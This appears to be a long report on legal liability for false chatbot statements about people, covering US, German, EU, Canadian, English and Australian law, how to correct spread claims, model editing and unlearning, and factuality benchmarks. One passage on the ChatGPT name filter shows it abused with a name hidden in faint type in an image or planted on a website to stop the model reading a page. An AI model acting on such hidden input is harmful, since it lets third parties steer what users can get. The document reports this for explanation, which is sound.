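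Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead in September 2026 and treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning one only on certain subjects. Keene must therefore prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny is a small outlet, and its article is the only available account of the ruling, so it needs to be checked against the ruling itself. Keene filed a new version of the complaint on 14 October, alleging that he complained to Google several times from May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI, and that false statements about him continued until late September 2026.

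The later statements differ from the first. If Google corrected the false claim about a life sentence and its AI then made a different mistake, the first complaint would be weaker evidence that Google knew about the new mistake. But Keene's more serious allegation against Google is that in June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an AI Overview again falsely described him as serving a life sentence. The amount Keene wants is unclear, since the complaint gives $2.5 million on its first page and $250 million later.

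### A company with cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that customers cancelled contracts and told the company it was because of what they found on Google. The complaint alleges that the sources cited in the AI Overview didn't support the statement.

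Wolf River probably isn't a public figure, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, so it may only have to prove negligence. The two sides disagree about what happened after the error was discovered. Google says it "acted quickly to fix it", according to Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, while The Star reports that Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success.

The size of the loss will also be disputed. Quinn Emanuel put the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the company suing Google claims damages of $110 million to $210 million. It told Google that it had lost nearly $25 million in sales in 2024. To recover that much, it would have to show that the AI Overview caused the wider fall in sales as well as the cancellations for which customers gave a reason.

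In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). No later ruling has been found, and none of the four plaintiffs is known to have won damages.

All four cases concern alleged inventions or mix-ups. So does Battle v. Microsoft, in which Bing merged the biography of an aerospace educator with that of a convicted man with a similar name. A court sent that dispute to private arbitration in October 2024. Courts have therefore said very little about laundered claims. Wolf River's case does include the first step towards one. Deccan Herald reports that the company found Reddit posts citing the false Google results, which means the AI Overview had become a root source.

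### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning may help the developer in court as evidence that readers wouldn't take an answer as fact and that the developer took some care.

There is a reasonable case for giving disclaimers weight. Courts consider the context of a statement, which is why an obvious parody isn't defamatory even if its sentences are false. A user who has read the warning knows to check anything important. The court in the Walters case said that unless the law made some allowance for known errors, a developer couldn't offer a chatbot at all without being liable for its mistakes. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google similarly argued in Keene's case that ordinary users wouldn't believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers.

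The opposite argument is that the same warning appears beside true and false answers, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Developers also want people to rely on their products. A search engine that puts an AI answer above all its other results, with links to sources, can't easily claim that nobody would believe it. Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that the reasoning in the Walters case may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. A Munich court has rejected a version of Google's argument under German law, though Connor reports that Google would appeal.

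The American rulings are more compatible than they look. In the Walters case, the court had evidence of exactly which warnings Riehl had seen. In Starbuck's case, Adams had no such evidence and postponed the question, and Durkin apparently did the same in Keene's. Delaware also doesn't require that the reader believed the statement, so one sceptical reader like Riehl might not defeat a claim there.

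A specific warning deserves more weight than a general one. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document he was asking about, which was a good reason to doubt that summary. A warning like "This comes from one anonymous post" would be equally useful to a reader, but it might not protect the developer because of the repetition rule.

### One false claim in four situations

Suppose the ferry story is false, and a port manager in an American state asks a chatbot about Marrowby. The chatbot answers that Marrowby ran a ferry aground in 2009, and the manager withdraws a job offer. The chatbot has published a false statement of fact that caused a loss. Whether Marrowby would win depends mainly on fault and Section 230, and both depend on where the story came from. Courts haven't settled most of these points, so what follows is a prediction.

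If the story came from a reputable news agency, Marrowby would probably lose a suit against the developer. Trusting such an agency is usually reasonable, and a court might extend the news agency defence to chatbots. The developer could also argue that Section 230 applies because the agency provided the information. Marrowby would do better to sue the agency. Marrowby would have a stronger case against the developer if the agency had written only that investigators were looking into whether Marrowby was to blame. The chatbot would then have presented an inquiry as a finding, and the developer couldn't blame the agency for that.

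Suppose the only source was an anonymous blog. An editor who knowingly relied on it would be much like a publisher who relied on an anonymous telephone call, the example in St. Amant. But no employee of the developer knew about the blog, so actual malice would be very hard to prove if Marrowby were a public figure. As a private person, Marrowby could argue that a careful developer would have built a system that doesn't state anonymous rumours as fact. Walters lost partly for lack of evidence about what a careful company would have done. Tests such as LaunderBench might help provide that evidence. Five of the twelve models rarely presented a weak claim as established, which suggests that other developers could achieve the same. The developer would still have its Section 230 argument.

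If the developer's claim record listed the story as having one anonymous source and the chatbot stated it as fact anyway, Marrowby would have good evidence of negligence. The record might not prove actual malice, since the newspaper's files didn't in the Sullivan case. Not keeping such records to avoid this legal risk would be a mistake if they would stop the chatbot from making the false statement. The lawyers in Bloomberg Government recommend keeping logs, partly because they can show good faith.

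If the model invented the story, the Section 230 argument would be at its weakest, because no blogger or agency supplied the story. Marrowby's main obstacle would be proving fault. St. Amant treats a made-up story as a strong sign of bad faith, but it assumes that a person made the story up. Marrowby would need evidence that the developer had neglected a reasonable precaution, such as making the chatbot search before it answers questions about accidents. The disclaimer would matter too, although a port manager who withdrew a job offer evidently believed the answer.

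Finally, suppose Marrowby had written to the developer a month earlier, enclosing an official report that named the real pilot. Someone at the company would then have had good reason to know the story was false before the port manager asked. Of the four cases, only this one gives Marrowby a realistic chance of proving actual malice. As Quinn Emanuel notes, courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so the letter couldn't make earlier answers reckless, but it could count against every later one.

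Much would depend on the letter. A bare denial is weak evidence, and a complaint about one false statement may not warn the company about a different one. Marrowby would also have to show that the letter reached someone responsible for the chatbot's answers who could have acted within a month. If a court held that Section 230 covered the answer because the story came from someone else's blog, the letter probably wouldn't help, however strong it was.

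## Defamation and data-protection law in other countries

In the United States, Marrowby's main difficulty would be proving that the developer was at fault. In Germany, someone who only wants a court to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove fault. If the statement damages their reputation, the defendant usually has to show that it is true. German courts have already applied these rules to AI answers.

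### The Munich injunction against Google

In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, two related publishing companies asked the Munich Regional Court for an interim injunction, a fast order that can bind a defendant before a full trial. On 20 January 2026, a search for their online shop and the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and falsely described the business as known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". A second search six days later produced different text with similar false claims.

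This was at least partly a mix-up. Both texts cited a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court granted most of the injunction anyway, because Google hadn't given a binding promise to stop and couldn't rule out that its system would produce the claims again. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

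News reports give different dates for the ruling. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dates it to Friday 12 June. That can't be right, because the judgment is dated 28 May and The Decoder first published *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) on 9 June.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that a search engine must act against a page in its results only after learning of an obvious violation. People need search engines to make sense of the internet, and a search engine can't check every page it lists. Google wanted the same rule to apply to AI Overviews.

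The Munich court refused because the overview, unlike a list of links, answered the question, arranged the material under its own headings and advised customers what to do. It also made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have discovered this by comparing the text with those pages, without contacting the people who wrote them. People can also find things online without AI Overviews, so liability for them doesn't threaten search itself.

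The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false connection. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could leave up any false claim that took some investigation to disprove. For similar reasons, the court held that Google couldn't use the exemption that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's content.

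The judges considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone complains, but they didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources.

The most useful part of the ruling for single-source claims concerns customer reviews. Google argued that complaints on review sites supported some of the statements, such as the claim that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. The court treated that claim as false because Google couldn't show that it was true. A few reviews by unknown users weren't enough, and Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them. If an AI Overview presented the anonymous post about Marrowby's ferry as fact, a court would probably treat the claim as false for the same reason.

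The publishers lost on two points. The overview had linked them to a debt collection agency, which isn't damaging in itself, so they had to prove it was untrue, and they didn't. The court also refused to ban a statement about how they sold subscriptions because it didn't find the statement in either overview. But the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost the same words.

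### Disclaimers and free speech

Google argued that the links show readers where the information comes from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a company is liable for a false statement even if readers could have checked it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to open every link.

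This is nearly the opposite of the Walters decision in Georgia, but ChatGPT had given Riehl specific warnings, and the Munich overview had none. A German court might give such warnings more weight than a row of links.

The court accepted that Google can rely on freedom of expression, but gave it little weight here because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. The court saw the overview mainly as a commercial product. It also gave less protection to opinions based on false facts, so an AI-generated opinion based on true facts might well be lawful. Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection.

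Google said in June that it would appeal, and no appeal decision is known so far.

### Other German rulings

In an order of 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court held xAI responsible for a false claim made by its chatbot, Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had posted a reply on X falsely stating that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from the federal government. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports as sources. The court held that xAI had adopted the claim by presenting it on Grok's account. Grok presents its statements to users as based on facts, so the court expected users to take them seriously.

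The order is a weak precedent because xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* also points out that the court took the case because the post was in German and aimed at German users, not simply because Grok is available in Germany. Someone in another country can't assume a German court would hear a similar complaint.

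A business that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable too. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in May 2026 against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic surgery. A consumer association brought the case, since the false claim flattered the doctors and could have misled patients. The court allowed a further appeal (text of the ruling, website of the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW).

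A Berlin court ruled four days after the Munich decision and seems to contradict it. A perfume company had complained that a search engine's AI answers listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim because the operator was only summarising other websites and wasn't using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to suppress too much.

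The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. One concerned whether a company used a trademark to promote its business, and the other whether a company made a false statement. The Berlin answers also summarised what the linked pages said, while the Munich overview went beyond them. A developer whose chatbot accurately summarised one bad page would probably cite the Berlin ruling, but the Munich court's treatment of the reviews suggests the developer would still lose in Munich.

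A copyright case about song lyrics may help courts decide who is responsible when a user asks a chatbot leading questions. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, the court held the operators of a language model responsible for its outputs unless the user provoked them, and simple prompts don't count as provocation. The ruling is under appeal. If courts took the same view of defamation, a developer would be responsible for its chatbot's answer when someone asks whether Marrowby is a safe pilot, but perhaps not for an accusation that a user coaxed out of it.

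### From companies to individuals

Individuals should be at least as well protected as the Munich publishers, because the court based its order on the general right of personality. That right belongs first to human beings, and German courts have extended it to companies.

Individuals also have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the publishers couldn't rely on because it protects only natural persons. The Munich court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law. A court might therefore decide an individual's case mainly under the GDPR, which might require the person to provide more of the evidence.

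### Accuracy as a legal duty

The GDPR covers information about any identifiable living person. Organisations that decide why and how to use such information must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right, with exceptions, to have data about them erased. An organisation normally has a month to respond. The person doesn't have to show that the error is defamatory, that anyone else saw it or that it did any harm, so the right to correction covers even a wrong birthday.

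In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask Google to remove search results linking to pages they say are inaccurate must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate. They must provide whatever evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, but they don't need to win a court case against the website first. Article 17 of the GDPR also has an exception for freedom of expression.

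These rights work better against inventions and mix-ups than against laundered claims. If a chatbot says that an anonymous post accuses Marrowby of running a ferry aground, it has described the post accurately, even if the accusation is false. But Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data, so Marrowby could at least ask the developer to add the denial.

The Vienna privacy group noyb has tried to enforce these rights against OpenAI. Its first complaint, to the Austrian regulator in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted murderer, while getting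 details such as his home town right.

By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT searched the web when asked about people and no longer repeated the false claim about Holmen. noyb objected that the claim might still be in the model, and asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to fix the model. Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision.

### "We cannot correct the model"

The GDPR makes no exception for systems that their developers can't correct. A task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse. It also found that warning users about errors is helpful but doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy. A company that can't change what a model has learned can often still stop the chatbot from saying it. Italy's regulator took this approach in April 2023, when it told OpenAI to let people have false data about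 them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.

One of developers' better replies is that a model contains statistical patterns and no records about people, so there is nothing in it to correct. Hamburg's data-protection authority agreed in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, but it held that people keep their rights over what a chatbot produces. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said later that year that whether a model stores personal data varies by model and depends on how easily someone could extract the data. This dispute affects noyb's demand that OpenAI fix the model, but it is largely irrelevant to a person who only wants the chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood.

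Developers can also argue that the law requires accuracy only in relation to a purpose, and that a chatbot's purpose is to generate plausible text. This argument is reasonable when a user asks for a short story, but much less so when the company offers the chatbot as a way to look things up. Their strongest reply is that blocking a name hides true information along with the false, which could harm the public more than a wrong birthday if the person is a government minister.

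### Canada, England and Australia

Organisers cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in 2025. MacIsaac has sued Google in Ontario, alleging that they cancelled because an AI Overview falsely attributed to the fiddler the convictions of someone with the same surname. No court is known to have ruled on the claim.

MacIsaac has to show that the words were defamatory, referred to MacIsaac and reached at least one other person. An Ontario court will then presume that they were false and caused harm, and Google will need a defence. In Grant v. Torstar (2009), Canada's Supreme Court created a defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest. It can cover an unverified accusation if the publisher attributes it, makes clear that nobody has verified it and reports both sides. Unlike a mix-up stated as fact, the wording suggested earlier for the minister's flights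 comes close to meeting those conditions.

English law makes it harder to bring a case because, since 2014, claimants have had to show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019) the UK Supreme Court held that judges must look at the statement's actual effect as well as its meaning. A false answer that only one sceptical person read, as in the Walters case, would probably fail this test.

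After that, the law favours the claimant. The publisher has to prove that the statement is true, and the repetition rule applies as it does in America. The court in Lachaux also kept an older rule that stops a publisher from arguing that other newspapers had already done the damage by printing the same allegation. Circular reporting is therefore less useful to a defendant than in an American actual malice case. English law also protects a publisher that reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. It is hard to say who held that belief when no employee reads a chatbot's answer first, but in England the developer, not the claimant, has to show that someone did.

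The first widely reported threat to sue over a chatbot's answer came from Australia. In March 2023, lawyers for Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, wrote to OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely said he was guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Hood later dropped the matter, so no court ruled on it.

In most Australian states, a person suing for defamation must now prove serious harm and must write to the publisher before suing, which gives the publisher a chance to offer a correction. In 2022 Australia's High Court held that Google hadn't published a newspaper article just by linking to it in ordinary search results. As in Munich, that defence would be harder to use for an AI answer in the company's own words.

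| System | What the person must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A false and damaging statement of fact, seen by someone else, and fault | Mainly damages |
| Germany | A statement that violates their right of personality; the defendant usually has to prove a damaging factual claim true | An order to stop, without proof of fault; damages if there was fault |
| EU data protection | Inaccurate data about them; harm matters only for compensation | Correction or erasure; compensation; a regulator can also order changes and impose fines |
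| Ontario | Defamatory words about them that reached someone else | Damages, and sometimes an order to stop |
| England | The same as in Ontario, plus serious harm | Damages, and sometimes an order to stop; data-protection rights similar to the EU's |
| Australia | The same as in Ontario, plus serious harm in most states | Damages, with a cap on the part for hurt and lost reputation; often a correction before any lawsuit |

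## Correcting a false claim that has already spread

A court order or a successful complaint usually binds one publisher or one AI company, but the false claim may be on hundreds of pages. The best order for correcting them usually follows the route by which the claim spread:

1. **The root source.** Ask whoever published the claim to correct the sentence itself and to date the correction.
2. **The outlets that copied it.** Send them the corrected original, starting with the outlets that others cite most.
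3. **The encyclopedia entry.** Show the editors that their sources no longer support the claim.
4. **Search indexes and AI products.** Ask search engines to fetch the changed pages again, and send AI companies the false answers with links to the corrections.
5. **The same questions again.** Repeat them after a week, after a month and whenever a company releases a new model.

Each correction provides evidence for the next request. A newspaper is more likely to change its story once the original publisher has withdrawn the claim, and Wikipedia's editors can cite the newspaper's correction.

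Correcting the chatbot first usually fails because it can find the claim again when it searches the web. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from saying that Ilse Marrowby ran a ferry aground, but the forum post and its 199 copies stay online. The next search may return a differently worded version, and the model may repeat it. Even if 190 of the 200 pages were corrected, a search that picked ten at random would have a 41% chance of including an uncorrected one. Real searches favour high-ranking pages, so those should be corrected first.

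A notice at the top of an article isn't enough if the false claim remains in the text, since a search system may fetch only the passage containing the claim, and a model trained on the article may learn the claim despite the notice.

This order has exceptions. If the claim is doing serious harm, the person should write to the AI company on the first day, and that letter may also matter later in court. If the AI invented the claim, there is no root source to fix, so the AI product is the first thing to correct. If the claim confuses two people, the original report may be accurate, and its publisher can help only by adding a detail that distinguishes them, such as an occupation.

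### Ten years to correct the date of a watch

The Casio F-91W is a cheap digital watch that went on sale in June 1989. In March 2009 an edit to its Wikipedia article introduced a false release year, 1991. In April 2011 a BBC article about the watch gave the same year, probably taken from Wikipedia, and editors then had a respected source for the false date.

People who checked with primary sources were repeatedly told the year was 1989. This didn't settle the matter, because Wikipedia prefers published secondary sources, and the BBC is usually a reliable one. In June 2019 KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, published a report on how the wrong year had spread. Editors cited it and restored 1989, ten years after the error appeared.

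The evidence for 1989 had existed all along, but not in a form Wikipedia's editors would accept. A correction from the BBC might have saved eight years by removing the best argument for keeping 1991. This is why seeking corrections from the outlets comes before seeking one from Wikipedia.

The correction didn't settle the date everywhere. Sam Talks Style's *The fascinating story of the Casio F-91W* (2021) gives 1991 as the year of release outside Japan. GearMoose's *An In-Depth Look At The Iconic Casio F-91W* notes the change on Wikipedia but still calls the date a mystery, and mentions magazine reviews that support 1991. The watch may have reached some countries later than others, so these pages may not be repeating the old error. But a chatbot that fetched them could tell a user that the date is disputed.

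### When Wikipedia asks for a published source

People can run into the same rule when the subject is their own life. In December 2022 the novelist Emily St. John Mandel asked for an interviewer to mention her divorce, because Wikipedia still described her as married. Slate published an interview that did, and editors updated the article. The information still came only from Mandel, but a harmless fact like this doesn't need an independent source.

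People can sometimes correct a Wikipedia article about themselves without giving an interview. Wikipedia lets editors cite a person's own website or social media account for uncontroversial facts about that person, provided it is clearly theirs. Someone whose article has the wrong birthday or home town can publish a short statement and link to it on the article's discussion page.

A personal statement is rarely enough to remove a false accusation. The person can still ask editors to delete the claim under the policy on living people, which is easier than getting them to state the opposite. If the article cites a newspaper, the edit history can show whether the claim was in the article first, which would suggest circular reporting. A court, regulator or former employer may also be willing to publish a statement that editors can cite.

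It's better to make these requests openly than to edit the page yourself. Search Engine Land warns that editing your own page is a conflict of interest and that editors watch closely for changes. Wikipedia also has a noticeboard for problems with biographies and a team of volunteers who answer emails from the people those biographies describe.

### What an AI company can change

Correcting a claim on the web doesn't change what a model has already learned, so a chatbot that answers from memory may keep repeating it. The company that runs the chatbot has five main ways to stop this. The times below are rough estimates and assume the company has already decided to act.

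| Method | How it works | Speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a page | The search system stops fetching the page | Hours or days | Hides everything else on the page, including any correction, but not the copies |
| Filtering a name | Software stops answers that contain the name | Hours or days | Hides true information and affects everyone with that name |
| Editing a fact | A program changes the weights that link a name to a fact | Minutes of computing, plus testing | Can damage other knowledge and often fails in ordinary use |
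| Unlearning | Extra training makes chosen information less likely to appear | Hours or days of computing, plus testing | Weakens knowledge of related people and subjects |
| Retraining | The company trains a new model without the false text | Months | Very expensive, and the claim returns if copies remain in the training text |

Blocking a page is useful when the page exists only to spread the claim, but it's a mistake when the publisher has corrected the page, because blocking also keeps the correction from the model.

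### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a fixed filter that checked the model's answer before the user saw it. 404 Media reports that the filter still worked when a user wrote "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left.

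The names included Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false answer, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation. Ars Technica first noticed the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, after OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within Hood's 28-day deadline. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* connects another block with a request to delete personal data.

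Complaints are therefore a likely explanation for some of the blocks, but OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the blocks. Turley hadn't sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters had sued, but ChatGPT still wrote his name normally.

David Mayer is a common name, and nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer had caused the block, if any had. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It lifted the block about a week after Reddit users drew attention to it. Until then, the block affected everyone called David Mayer. For example, a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

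People could also abuse the filter. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading the page. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's service for developers, so products other companies built with it could still have repeated the false claims.

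The block on Hood's name also hid the fact that Hood had helped to expose the bribery scandal. A better filter would look for the false claim instead of the name. A second model could block answers asserting that Marrowby ran a ferry aground and allow answers correcting the story. This filter would make some mistakes, but other people named Marrowby could still use the chatbot.

### Editing one fact in the weights

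Model editing tries to change one fact without retraining the model. Many recent methods look for a layer of the model where its internal state at the end of a person's name strongly affects the answer. If k is the state going into the chosen weights W, and m is the state coming out that would produce the new answer, the program looks for a change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

The double bars measure the distance between the two states. A second term penalises changes to a sample of unrelated facts.

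Editing a model works best when a right answer can replace the wrong one, such as 1989 for 1991. With a false accusation, the truth may be that nothing happened, so the obvious edit is a denial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that editing a model with a denial can make it repeat the claim being denied. In one example, the unedited model correctly gave French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. After an edit stating that her mother tongue was not English, the model answered "English".

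Researchers tried nine editing methods on Llama 3 8B. The edited models gave the answer that the edit had denied in 76 to 86% of cases on one dataset and 34 to 56% on another. The researchers think the methods link the name directly to the answer, and that the "not" between them has little effect. Inserting "Marrowby did not run a ferry aground" could therefore make a model more likely to repeat the false story.

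Edits that replace one answer with another also work less well than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct questions that three open models had got wrong. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual test, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word as it writes and cuts off anything it adds afterwards. When the models had to write their own answers, success fell to 39% on the edited question and 35% on a rephrased version. The best result for any combination of method and model was 69%, or 58% after rephrasing. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success dropped to about 10%, which is a serious problem for a company that receives thousands of complaints.

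After a model is edited to change an answer, the old answer often survives inside it. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a short input that, when placed before a question, brings back the model's original answer. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using three models and five editing methods. It recovered 80% of the original answers, but using it requires access to the model's internal inputs. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type, recovered 49%.

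An ordinary user is unlikely to type such a prompt by accident, so an edit could still protect someone in everyday use. But these experiments used fairly small models and give little reason to rely on editing alone.

### Unlearning a person

Unlearning adjusts a model's weights to make chosen statements less likely, usually while also training it on other text so that it doesn't lose too much else. In principle, this suits a false accusation better than editing does, because it doesn't need a replacement answer.

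In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) used three such methods to make models forget Elon Musk. They then asked multiple-choice questions that described Musk without naming him, choosing only questions that the original model had answered correctly. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model that reasons in writing before it answers, still got 58 to 69% right and wrote Musk's name in its reasoning on about nine questions in ten. Its accuracy on questions about related people fell from 100% to between 74 and 77%. Llama 3 8B forgot more about Musk, but it also lost about half or more of its correct answers about related people.

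The researchers also tested one of the methods on less famous people. The model didn't write the forgotten name in its reasoning, but it still answered 60 to 90% of the indirect questions correctly. A company that checked only for the name would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. A question about a harbour pilot with Marrowby's career might still bring up the ferry.

Changing the language can also bring back removed information. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed facts about fictional authors from Llama 3 in English. The model then passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian, and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. They used one unlearning method for this comparison, so other methods may do better or worse.

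Methods that remove more unwanted knowledge from a model also tend to do more damage to the rest of its knowledge. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), three methods reduced Qwen3-8B's scores on facts it was meant to forget by 22 to 27%, and its scores on facts it was meant to keep by 11 to 24%. On a Llama model, the gentlest method did almost no damage but reduced the unwanted knowledge by only 2%. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) cites several studies in which rephrased or hostile questions recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge, and notes that the problem is worse for people and other named subjects because so many facts connect to them.

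Most of these tests were attempts to remove everything about a person. Removing one false claim is a smaller task and might do less damage, but a model could still repeat the claim when someone asks about it indirectly.

Baser and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the strongest guarantee but say it is impractical for models in use. No company will retrain a large model to correct a claim about one harbour pilot. But companies regularly train new models, and the next one will learn from whatever is on the web when they collect the text, which is another reason to correct the sources first. In the meantime, a company can filter the claim and give the model a corrected claim record whenever it searches for the person.

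### Complaining and checking again

OpenAI has accepted requests to correct personal data through an online form since 2023. In its privacy policy, the company has warned that it may not be able to fix every error and has offered to remove the person's information from ChatGPT's answers instead. Someone who accepts that offer should ask whether it means blocking the name. Google has one form for legal complaints and another for search results that are outdated because the page has changed. Microsoft also has a form for complaints about Bing. The publishers in the Munich case found that using the right form matters.

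A useful complaint includes the exact question, the date, the full answer and its links, the false sentence, and the evidence against it. The person should keep a copy in case of a later dispute.

Nobody seems to have measured how long false answers usually last after a complaint. The only figures from lawsuits are for individual cases, at least eight days in the Munich case and, according to James Keene's lawsuit, more than a year in his. People whose complaints succeed quickly have little reason to sue, so the delays in court cases are probably longer than usual.

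One answer without the false claim doesn't show that a correction has worked, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. If the claim appears in one answer in ten, someone would have to ask 22 times, in separate conversations, for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Some of those questions should use different wording, describe the person instead of naming them, or be in another language, since the experiments suggest that a suppressed claim is most likely to reappear in response to such questions.

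## Testing how a system handles thinly sourced claims

Someone who has complained about a false claim can ask a chatbot about it again to see whether the chatbot still repeats it. A developer needs to know how the chatbot treats thinly sourced claims in general, including those nobody has complained about. The best-known tests of factual accuracy can't show this, because they don't vary how many sources a claim has.

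### What the best-known tests measure

The simplest tests ask short questions that have one right answer and that models usually have to answer from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 such questions built from OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA, which had some wrong answers in its key and many near-identical questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy on the new set of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

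Scores on these questions depend on how often a model says "I don't know". *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should guess. The average refusal rate then fell from 15% to under 1%. The test is now a fairer measure of what models have stored, but a worse guide to how they behave when someone asks about a harbour pilot and a wrong guess can do harm.

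Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models from −100 to 100 by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for refusals. Around the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it refused. A model with 68% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate would be wrong on 16% of all questions.

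*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages scores from four tests, which cover images, memory, search and faithfulness to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 68.8%, in December 2025.

OpenAI has its own test about people, PersonQA, which it describes as an evaluation that "aims to elicit hallucinations" (quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*). Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports PersonQA hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

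Researchers developed FActScore in 2023 to test longer answers. It splits an answer into single claims and checks whether external evidence supports each one, according to *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026). A biography that mixes up two people with the same name could score well, since each sentence might be true of one of them. The method also inherits errors in the evidence. If the evidence had been Wikipedia's article on the Boston College scandal as it stood in 2013, the false claim about Joe Streater would have counted as supported.

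Fact-checkers such as Full Fact instead ask chatbots about false claims already in circulation. They can test only claims that somebody has investigated, which leaves out most rumours about private people.

None of these tests distinguishes ten copies of a claim from ten independent sources, and neither does checking whether a chatbot's links support its sentences. A chatbot that states the ferry story and links to a newspaper that printed it passes that check.

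### Newer tests that vary the sources

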